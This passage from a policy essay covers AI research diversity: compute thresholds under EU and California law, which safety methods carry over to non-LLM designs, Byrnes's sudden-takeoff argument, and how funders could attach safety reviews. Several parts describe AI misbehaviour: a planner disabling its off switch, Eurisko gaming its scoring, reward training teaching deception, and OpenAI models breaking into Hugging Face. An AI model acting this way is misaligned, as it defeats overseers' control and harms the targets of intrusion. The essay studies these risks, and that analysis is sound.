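| EU, basic duties | About 10²³ operations and general abilities | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | No |
| EU, designated systemic risk | Capability or impact, as judged by the European Commission | Only after a decision |
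| California, basic duties | More than 10²⁶ operations | No |
| California, full duties | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | No |

Of these rules, only the EU's option of designating individual models could cover a small, efficient and dangerous system. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. One criterion is how well a model learns new tasks, which would favor designating the team's model. But the criteria also include the number of weights, the size of the dataset, the computation used and the number of users, and an unreleased, data-efficient model could score low on most of these.

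The Commission would also have to find out that the model existed. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission was reviewing information about safety measures from more than 30 companies, which it had not named, and had a panel of 60 experts to advise it. The panel can alert the Commission to a risky model, but only if someone outside the company knows enough about it to be worried.

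*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models that companies use only internally. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its weakness is in identifying which small developers to investigate.

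The Commission can change the threshold or add others, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), but it is probably now under pressure to raise it. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that dozens of models would soon exceed a threshold set for the technology of 2023, and that experts and EU governments wanted an update. A higher threshold would exempt ordinary models from the extra duties, but would leave an unusually efficient model even further below it.

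### Which safety work would carry over

Even a team that wanted to take precautions would find some of the existing research unsuitable. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between the technique that researchers use and the kind of system they build with it. For example, how hard a classifier is to interpret depends on the technique. A deep neural network is hard to interpret, while a simple decision tree, which sorts cases by applying a series of tests to the original data, is much easier.

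Research on interpreting transformers would carry over poorly to a system built on a different approach. If the new system stored its knowledge as a program, it would have no weights or layers to examine. If it were another kind of neural network, researchers could still use general methods, such as disabling one part and seeing what changes, but they would have to work out from scratch what its weights represent.

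Methods for training LLMs on human feedback would also lose much of their value. They start with a model that has learned from text to produce many kinds of answers, and make the kinds people prefer more likely. A system that learned from scratch by pursuing rewards wouldn't start with that range of human-like answers, so rewarding it for pleasing people might teach it to deceive them instead.

Most of the company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were about one of these two subjects.

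Capability tests would mostly carry over, because they measure what a system can do, not how it learned to do it. Testers could use the same test to check whether an LLM or a symbolic planner can break into a computer network. They would have to write new code to connect a new kind of system to the test, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how much that code can affect the score.

Most security measures would carry over too, since access controls and activity logs work for any kind of software. But developers might need to protect a new learning rule that fits on a few pages or in an engineer's memory, rather than a large model's weights, which fill many gigabytes. Incident reporting depends even less on the design, because anyone can describe what went wrong. However, a developer below the threshold may have no duty to report it.

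Theories about goals and incentives would carry over best to a new approach. A planner that chooses whatever raises its expected score will disable its off switch if doing so raises that score, whatever technique produced the planner. Doug Lenat's Eurisko exploited its own scoring system decades before anyone trained an LLM. Developers can use such theories to identify problems to look for in a new system, but the theories don't include ready-made ways to prevent those problems.

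### Five years behind

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also looked at which safety problems researchers connect with which techniques. They searched an AAAI archive of about 111,000 documents, including about 11,000 research papers; most of the rest were media articles. They sorted techniques into 14 categories and safety problems into 22, then counted the research papers from 2010 to 2018 that mentioned both a technique and a safety problem.

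Papers on reliability, privacy and transparency mentioned a wide range of techniques. Adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a system, appeared only with neural networks. The problem of giving a system the right goals appeared only with reinforcement learning.

These counts show what researchers discussed, which isn't the same as what would transfer to a new design. Eurisko had the wrong goal without using modern reinforcement learning, so the last result probably reflects a gap in the research. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the archive may also have missed venues for research on safe reinforcement learning. They recommend that safety papers specify which techniques and kinds of system they cover, which would make it easier to find out what applies to a new design.

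Hernández-Orallo and colleagues estimate that safety research follows a popular approach to AI by about five years, a delay that would matter if the approach changed suddenly. Research on representing explicit knowledge, the basis of expert systems, took its largest share of AI papers in the mid-1980s but its largest share of safety-related papers in the early 1990s. Autonomous agents rose to prominence in the late 1990s and peaked in safety research in the early 2000s.

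The estimate is rough because it rests on only about 1,500 safety-related papers spread over almost five decades. Safety research is now a much larger field and might react faster. The delay did little damage in the 1980s, when a failing expert system might recommend the wrong disk controller. A similar delay would matter much more if a new approach became extremely powerful within a year or two.

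### Byrnes's argument for a sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's plan for guardrails, thinks this will probably happen. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that a small group will develop a "brain-like" AI that goes from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years. By superintelligent he means much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. ("Foom" is slang for such a rapid rise.) His views on the danger are at the pessimistic end of the field. Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, gives Byrnes's estimate of the chance of disaster as 90 percent.

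The argument has five main premises:

1. LLMs will never become superintelligent.
2. There is a much better learning algorithm, and it is fairly simple.
3. Training with it will take very little computing power.
4. Once it does anything impressive, very little research will separate it from superintelligence.
5. Its developers probably won't release the early versions.

Byrnes assumes that LLMs will fall short, but doesn't defend this premise in the essay. His example of what LLMs couldn't do in 2025 was founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Success in the ARC-AGI-3 games is far short of that, but it makes a permanent limit on LLMs less likely. Byrnes also predicted that LLMs would remain research aids, comparable to code editors and search engines. Andrš notes that AI companies now report that AI systems are heavily involved in their research,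 which makes this prediction look doubtful. If LLMs become capable researchers, they may find the new algorithm themselves, and the change would then begin inside a frontier laboratory.

Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a simple algorithm exists. The brain's outer layer, the cortex, has a similar structure throughout, and its design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Evolution had little time to change that design after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

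One objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now, given the potential profits. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in profitable technologies, but points out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. Short mathematical proofs can also take decades to find.

The brain is good evidence that a better learner is possible. It is weaker evidence that the learner would quickly become powerful, because people had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before they began farming. Computers could go through a similar course of learning much faster, but an AI would still have to learn some things by experiment, at the speed of the outside world.

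**It needs little computing power.** Byrnes guesses that a human-level system could be trained from scratch on something like one consumer graphics card, with 1,000 times less computation than LLMs used in 2022. He puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so his figure implies at most 2 × 10²². Ten H100 chips could do that in about two months at 40 percent of their peak speed. That is below even the 10²³ operations at which the EU's basic duties begin. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations would be able to train such a system, so he thinks monitoring large data centres would help only slightly.

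A reply below the essay argues that scale would still matter at first. Early versions of an algorithm are usually inefficient, so someone with a large cluster of chips would get useful results long before someone with a single graphics card. The commenter imagines a system that matches top experts but needs 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime. On Byrnes's figures, that would be about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, above the EU threshold. Whether regulators would get any warning therefore depends largely on how inefficient the first dangerous version was.

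Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take zero to 30 person-years of work. A company of 15 people, the size of Ndea, could do 30 person-years of work in two years. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about LLMs, implies millions of person-years for the same progress.

He bases this on how the two kinds of system learn. Like Silver and Sutton, he thinks that imitating people can't take LLMs far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with Go. He expects that reaching human level would be the hard part, and that whatever got the system there would also take it past that level.

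The commenter replies that a simple idea can still take years to develop. The core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet today's models took many years of research. Chess and Go programs also took many years to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of champions. The commenter estimates that even with AlphaZero's method, going from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best players would take 30 to 300 times more computation.

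Earlier changes of approach in AI support the commenter's view of capability but not of attention. Researchers switched to deep networks within about a year of AlexNet's victory in 2012, but ChatGPT took another decade. Still, capability that rises gradually with computation can rise quickly over time. If Byrnes's 2 × 10²² operations were enough for a human-level system, a company with a large cluster could immediately use 300 times as many, or 6 × 10²⁴, and remain below the EU threshold.

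A commenter on another essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, objects that general arguments for smooth progress would also seem to rule out the human lead over other animals, which came from a modest change to an ape's brain. The example shows that a small change in design can have very large effects, but not that those effects arrive within two years.

Companies release LLMs partly because they need revenue to pay for the next training run. Byrnes thinks a team with low computing costs wouldn't need that revenue, and that its engineers would rather improve the system than turn it into a product. The first superintelligence might then appear without warning, before its developers had finished testing it.

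The usual reply is that frontier laboratories would adopt the idea. They could combine an early version with their LLMs, as the commenter suggests, so its effects would appear in ordinary products and change existing trends more gradually. The work would also move to companies with safety staff and legal duties. But adoption would remove any shortage of computing power. By Byrnes's figure, the computation that went into Grok 4 would be enough for 25,000 complete training runs. Byrnes expects the rise to be even faster if others learn how the method works. The reply also assumes that the team publishes its idea or that someone leaks it.

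The premises depend on one another, so doubts about each add up. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 percent. Byrnes would give most of them a much higher probability. The usual evidence is also uninformative under his theory, because he expects the dangerous approach to look like a niche research topic until shortly before it succeeds. Monty can so far only recognise household objects, which would neither support nor weaken his case.

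Safety researchers would have a problem even if only part of the argument were right, however. The commenter expects powerful versions to run on large clusters more than a year before they could run on a graphics card. A warning of a year or two would still be shorter than the five-year delay that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found. Byrnes wants researchers to work on alignment and on ways of testing such systems in isolation while the approach is still obscure. He doesn't expect the new AI to help much with this, because he thinks that by the time it could do useful alignment research, inventing a superintelligence would be easier for it.

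A system that kept learning after release would make capability tests less reliable, though they otherwise carry over well to a new approach. It might fail a hacking test at release and learn to hack within days. Testers would have to keep testing it or find out how quickly it learned.

### More bets, more accidents

In Kitcher's models, variety helps because only one approach has to succeed. Similar arithmetic applies to accidents. Suppose each independent project has a 2 percent chance of producing a powerful design that is safe and a 1 percent chance of producing one that is dangerous and gets out of control.

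| Number of projects | At least one safe design | At least one dangerous design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 40 | 55% | 33% |

Safe designs are more likely than dangerous ones in every row, but that isn't enough to justify 40 projects. A safe design does most of its good when other developers adopt it, which they may refuse to do if it is slower or more expensive, but a dangerous design can cause a disaster even if no other developer adopts it.

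These numbers are invented, and real projects aren't equally risky. Inception's faster text generators and World Labs' virtual spaces seem unlikely to produce a sudden jump in general ability, but a learner that needed a hundredth of the data might. Such a learner would also add the most to progress, so funders who supported only the harmless projects would miss some of the benefits of variety.

Developers' descriptions of their work may not help funders decide what to support. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to build a more powerful successor to LLMs describes the work in terms associated with safety, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He thinks they are sincere but mistaken. He also worries that campaigns against LLMs will help these developers, who can truthfully say that they don't like LLMs either. His criticism doesn't apply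 to everyone, because a readable program is easier to inspect than a neural network. But a design that is easier to control at a given level of ability can still increase the overall danger by making much greater ability possible.

Concentrating research in a few large companies wouldn't remove the risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report, which Andrš quotes, a research model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. A field with a single approach is also exposed to any flaw all its systems share, but safety researchers can study one kind of system in depth, and regulators know which companies to watch.

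### Safety staff and published policies

A small team may not have anyone to do the safety work. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives an idea of how much work models with systemic risk require. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer has to assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

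Four separate people in these jobs would have been a third of AMI Labs' 12 employees at its first funding round. The Commission's report allows for proportionality, so a small company might be able to do less. But the jobs exist partly so that the people in them can check one another, which is difficult when everyone is working on the same model and hoping for the same result.

Safety policies matter for the same reason. A useful policy names the abilities that would require stronger safeguards, the tests for detecting them and the person who can stop a training run. It is unclear how many new laboratories publish anything this specific. The Decoder's report on Core Automation and Flapping Airplanes doesn't mention a safety policy, but a short article about fundraising might leave one out. Arab48 names only some of the EU code's signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft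 and Mistral, and all those it names are established companies.

In its 2024 founding statement, Safe Superintelligence promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how the company measures capabilities and safety, and its secrecy about its technical ideas makes checking harder. Publishing those ideas would let outside researchers prepare for a new kind of system, but on Byrnes's account it would also let thousands of others build one.

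## Who could pay for variety, and on what terms

Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months of its launch. Less than a year later, investors valued it at $32 billion, though it still had no public roadmap. Radical Ventures attributed this to the company's hires and its goal rather than anything it had demonstrated. Few other funders would pay so much on such loose terms, but venture capital funds have to return money to their own investors, usually within about ten years.

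An investor who wants 25 percent a year needs to get back almost 5 times the money if the payoff comes after seven years. AlexNet came 26 years after the 1986 backpropagation paper, and over that period the same investor would need to get back about 330 times the money. A government content with 5 percent a year would need about 3.6 times. Early products such as cheque readers would shorten the wait, but many ideas have no such product.

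### How new laboratories end

Radical Ventures expects a new laboratory to join the frontier, be absorbed by a larger company, or run out of money.

Joining the frontier takes tens of billions of dollars, a product with growing sales and an uninterrupted supply of chips. One company attempting it is Thinking Machines Lab, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, which raised $2 billion in its first round at a valuation of $12 billion. Its first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune models (Singh). In July 2026 the company released an open-weights model called Inkling (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). If the company succeeds, customers will have another supplier and outside researchers will have another model to study. But both products are based on ordinary deep learning, so they won't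 add a new approach to the field.

The company has struggled to keep its team together. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January, according to Exame's *Executivos deixam startup de Mira Murati e retornam à OpenAI* (2026). By April the company had lost five members of its founding team to Meta. The Next Web (2026) reports that rivals have offered top researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million, a twentieth of the company's first funding round.

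New laboratories can offer shares that might one day be worth billions, but shares in Google or Meta are safer and easier to sell (Fortune, 2026). A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that the departures from Thinking Machines "have more to do with money than otherwise". If so, they aren't evidence that its research was going badly. The departures didn't deter investors. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion, and Стаценко, in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, reported that the company planned to raise $5 billion even though a third of its team had left.

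Radical Ventures treats absorption as its base case. Aesop Academy (2026) describes four such deals in five days in May 2026, but it is relaying another site's list, so the details are uncertain. Mistral, a French developer of LLMs, bought Emmi AI, a Viennese company with more than 30 researchers working on models of physical processes. Google DeepMind reportedly paid $80 million to $90 million for the team at Contextual AI, through a technology licence. Licences and hiring deals don't trigger the same review by competition authorities as an ordinary takeover. Radical Ventures also describes deals of this type and says regulators are giving them more attention.

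A large company that absorbs a team can give it the chips to test its idea properly, and can combine the idea with its own models. It can also assign the team to its existing LLM, in which case the field loses an independent attempt. You can tell which happened by checking what the team is working on a year later.

Radical Ventures says that many investors now regard elite researchers as an asset class, which gives them some protection if a laboratory fails commercially, because its team can still be sold. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Discovery Loop had hired 43 people when it raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million per employee. This protection encourages investors to back strange ideas, but only if famous researchers propose them. It doesn't keep work on an idea going after the team is sold, and some deals leave investors with little or nothing.

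VERSES AI shows what happens when nobody buys a company's technology. It had sold shares on a stock exchange, so it wasn't a typical venture-backed laboratory, but it needed revenue just as urgently. Its cash fell from $4.82 million to $3.26 million in the three months to June 2025, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. At that rate, the remaining cash would last about six months. The company chose portfolio management as its first market and was also applying its technology to ARC-AGI-3, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary*.

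In its closing statement, VERSES AI (2026) said it had spent four months looking for new funding, a merger partner or a buyer for its assets, without closing a deal. Two senior executives resigned over disputes that included unpaid wages. Anyone can still read the AXIOM paper and use the code, but they would have to build a new team to continue the work.

### What public agencies can sustain

Jensen and colleagues argue that exploring new approaches takes sustained effort that usually only governments fund. They favour dedicated institutes that keep specialists from several fields together long enough for collaborations to mature and for students to join. Most of them work at universities, which would receive much of this money, so they have a stake in the proposal. But the Canadian programme that kept Hinton, LeCun and Bengio meeting before 2012 is a good example in their favour.

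Public agencies aren't always patient, however. ARIA dropped part of its Safeguarded AI programme less than two years after starting it. That may have been the right decision, but it could make researchers planning ten years of work doubt that their funding would last.

Computing power is the bigger limitation. A public programme with $100 million could give 100 teams $1 million each, which is enough for small experiments. Even if it gave all the money to one team, that would be less than a tenth of what AMI Labs raised in its first round. Grants of $1 million suit small systems like Monty. They are too small for the next stage, when an idea has worked on a small problem and needs a much larger test, but has no results that would persuade an investor. AXIOM was at that stage when VERSES closed.

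### What the ARC Prize rewarded

Philanthropists need neither votes nor profits, so they can support neglected work such as LawZero's. They can also offer a prize, which lets them pay only for results without having to guess which approach will succeed.

The ARC Prize is a good test of this method because its founders, Chollet and Knoop, wanted to encourage alternatives to scaling. Its winners have still mostly used neural networks. The hybrid that won the first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 was built around a small LLM. In the 2025 contest, the top-scoring team also used a small language model, with extra training on puzzles, and the first paper award went to the Tiny Recursive Model, a neural network with about 7 million weights. CompressARC, which also won an award, finds short descriptions of a puzzle, much as Chollet recommends, but does so by training a small network with gradient descent.

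The prize therefore rewarded alternatives to scale more than alternatives to deep learning. One explanation is that deep learning is better, even on a test designed to expose its weaknesses. Another is that prizes favour methods that people can adapt quickly. If 100 equally good teams compete for $1 million, each will win $10,000 on average. That may justify spending a few weeks adapting an existing network, but it won't support someone who needs five years to develop a new learning procedure.

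A sponsor could reserve a prize for systems without neural networks. Judges would then have to decide whether to accept a program that a neural network helped find, and they might give the prize to a worse solution because it was made without one.

### Three hurdles for governments

Klinger and colleagues name three hurdles for any government that wants to preserve variety.

Officials, like researchers, gain more from supporting the technology with the best prospects today. For example, a minister can announce a new LLM company before the next election.

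Applicants know more about their own work than funding officials do. A team could add a few hand-written rules to an ordinary transformer and call it neurosymbolic to get a grant for unconventional research. Unfashionable work is also harder to assess because fewer independent experts understand it.

Public research budgets are small compared with those of large technology companies. Klinger and colleagues doubt that public funding will change the field's direction much without rules that change what companies do. If regulation led the frontier laboratories to spend even 1 percent of their nearly $400 billion in funding differently, it would redirect nearly $4 billion, about 40 times the budget of a $100 million public programme.

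The OECD essay proposes supply measures, which give researchers money, training, data and computing power, and demand measures, which make people want systems that deep learning doesn't already provide. The table evaluates the main proposals.

| Measure | How an official could choose | When to stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for work outside deep learning | Few active teams and a promising small result | A serious attempt shows no progress | Applicants can relabel ordinary work |
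| Public computing power and data | Open competition for access | Users mostly repeat what companies do | GPUs favour neural networks |
| More researchers in the public sector | Subjects that are losing their teachers | Enough teams can train their own successors | Graduates may leave for companies |
| New benchmarks | A real need, such as learning from little data | Ordinary systems meet the need | Developers may train for the test |
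| Programmes for neglected sectors | A problem that current products don't solve | Someone solves it | An ordinary network may be enough |
| Penalties for harm, such as environmental damage | Measured harm | The harm falls far enough | Companies may just make networks more efficient |

With demand measures, officials only have to identify a problem, not predict which approach will solve it. A health ministry could offer a contract for diagnosing a rare disease from 200 patient records and open it to any method. If a neural network won, the ministry would still get a way to diagnose the disease, but the contract wouldn't have increased variety. A government that wants variety for its own sake has to use supply measures.

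Supply measures can also fail to increase variety. The OECD essay recommends stronger public research because universities tend to cover more topics than companies do. But some elite universities don't, so giving more money to the usual grant winners might fund more of the same research. Klinger and colleagues suggest that smaller universities may be helping to keep research diverse.

Neither source establishes how much a government should spend. The OECD essay acknowledges that nobody has measured how much resilience, creativity or inclusion is lost when research narrows, and Klinger and colleagues say the evidence is too thin to recommend particular measures with confidence. This uncertainty is a reason to start with small programmes and compare their results.

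### Choosing an approach and knowing when to stop

An official can't reliably predict which approach will work, but can count how many people are working on each. Klinger and colleagues suggest estimating a "minimum viable threshold", the level of activity below which a research topic can't sustain itself. Suppose one approach has 200 active teams and another has three, one of them led by a professor about to retire. A grant for one more team would make almost no difference to the first approach, but it could determine whether anyone still teaches the second in ten years.

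Neglect alone is a bad reason to fund an idea, since researchers often abandon ideas that don't work. An agency could fund neglected ideas in stages. With $100 million, it might give 20 teams $2 million each, then give the best three $10 million each, and spend the remaining $30 million on one large test.

A funding agency should decide whether to continue supporting a method based on how fast it is improving. Suppose a new method gets 40 percent of answers wrong after 100 training examples, 30 percent after 1,000 and 21 percent after 10,000, while a well-tuned neural network gets 20, 17 and 15 percent wrong. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 6, so a larger test is worth paying for. If the gap were still 20 points, the agency should probably stop. If it does stop, it should record why the method failed, so that someone can try again if a new chip or dataset removes the obstacle.

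### Terms a funder could set

Staged funding gives a funder the chance to attach conditions to each payment.

The first condition would be milestones on shared benchmarks. Before work began, the team and the funder would agree on the tests, the method to compare against and what would count as failure. Someone outside the team would run the tests and give both methods the same tuning budget. AXIOM's assessment used games that VERSES had designed. A condition like this would have required at least some games designed by others.

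The second condition would be publishing negative results. Teams would deposit their code, data and records of failed experiments with the funder, which would release them if the project ended. Investors might object, because those records are part of what a buyer would pay for. A public agency or charity has less reason to keep them private. The funder could still hold back details that would help someone build a dangerous system.

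The third would be a safety review before each large increase in scale. Reviewers should test what the system can do and how quickly it learns new skills, rather than rely on how much computing power it used. They shouldn't own shares in the company, and the funder should withhold the next payment until the reviewers are satisfied. A $200,000 review would take a tenth of a $2 million grant but less than 1 percent of the budget for a $30 million test, so small projects should need only a brief check.

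These terms could favour established methods. Researchers tend to build benchmarks around tasks that current systems can attempt, and large companies already have staff who can prepare for a safety review. If funders had set strict milestones in the late 1990s, they might have dropped neural networks in favour of support vector machines.

An agency could answer part of this objection by measuring improvement instead of current performance, and by letting each team choose one test on which it expects its approach to do well. Brief reviews for small projects would keep the cost down. But a method that needs better hardware may show no improvement for years, as neural networks might have done on 1970s machines. The agency could therefore set aside perhaps a tenth of its budget for small long-term grants without performance milestones, enough to keep a few people working on each such method and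 teaching it to students.

A funder can impose conditions only on teams that need its money. Safe Superintelligence could raise billions without a public roadmap, so it would have no reason to accept milestones from a public agency. Only investors acting together, or the law, could require safety reviews at laboratories like that.
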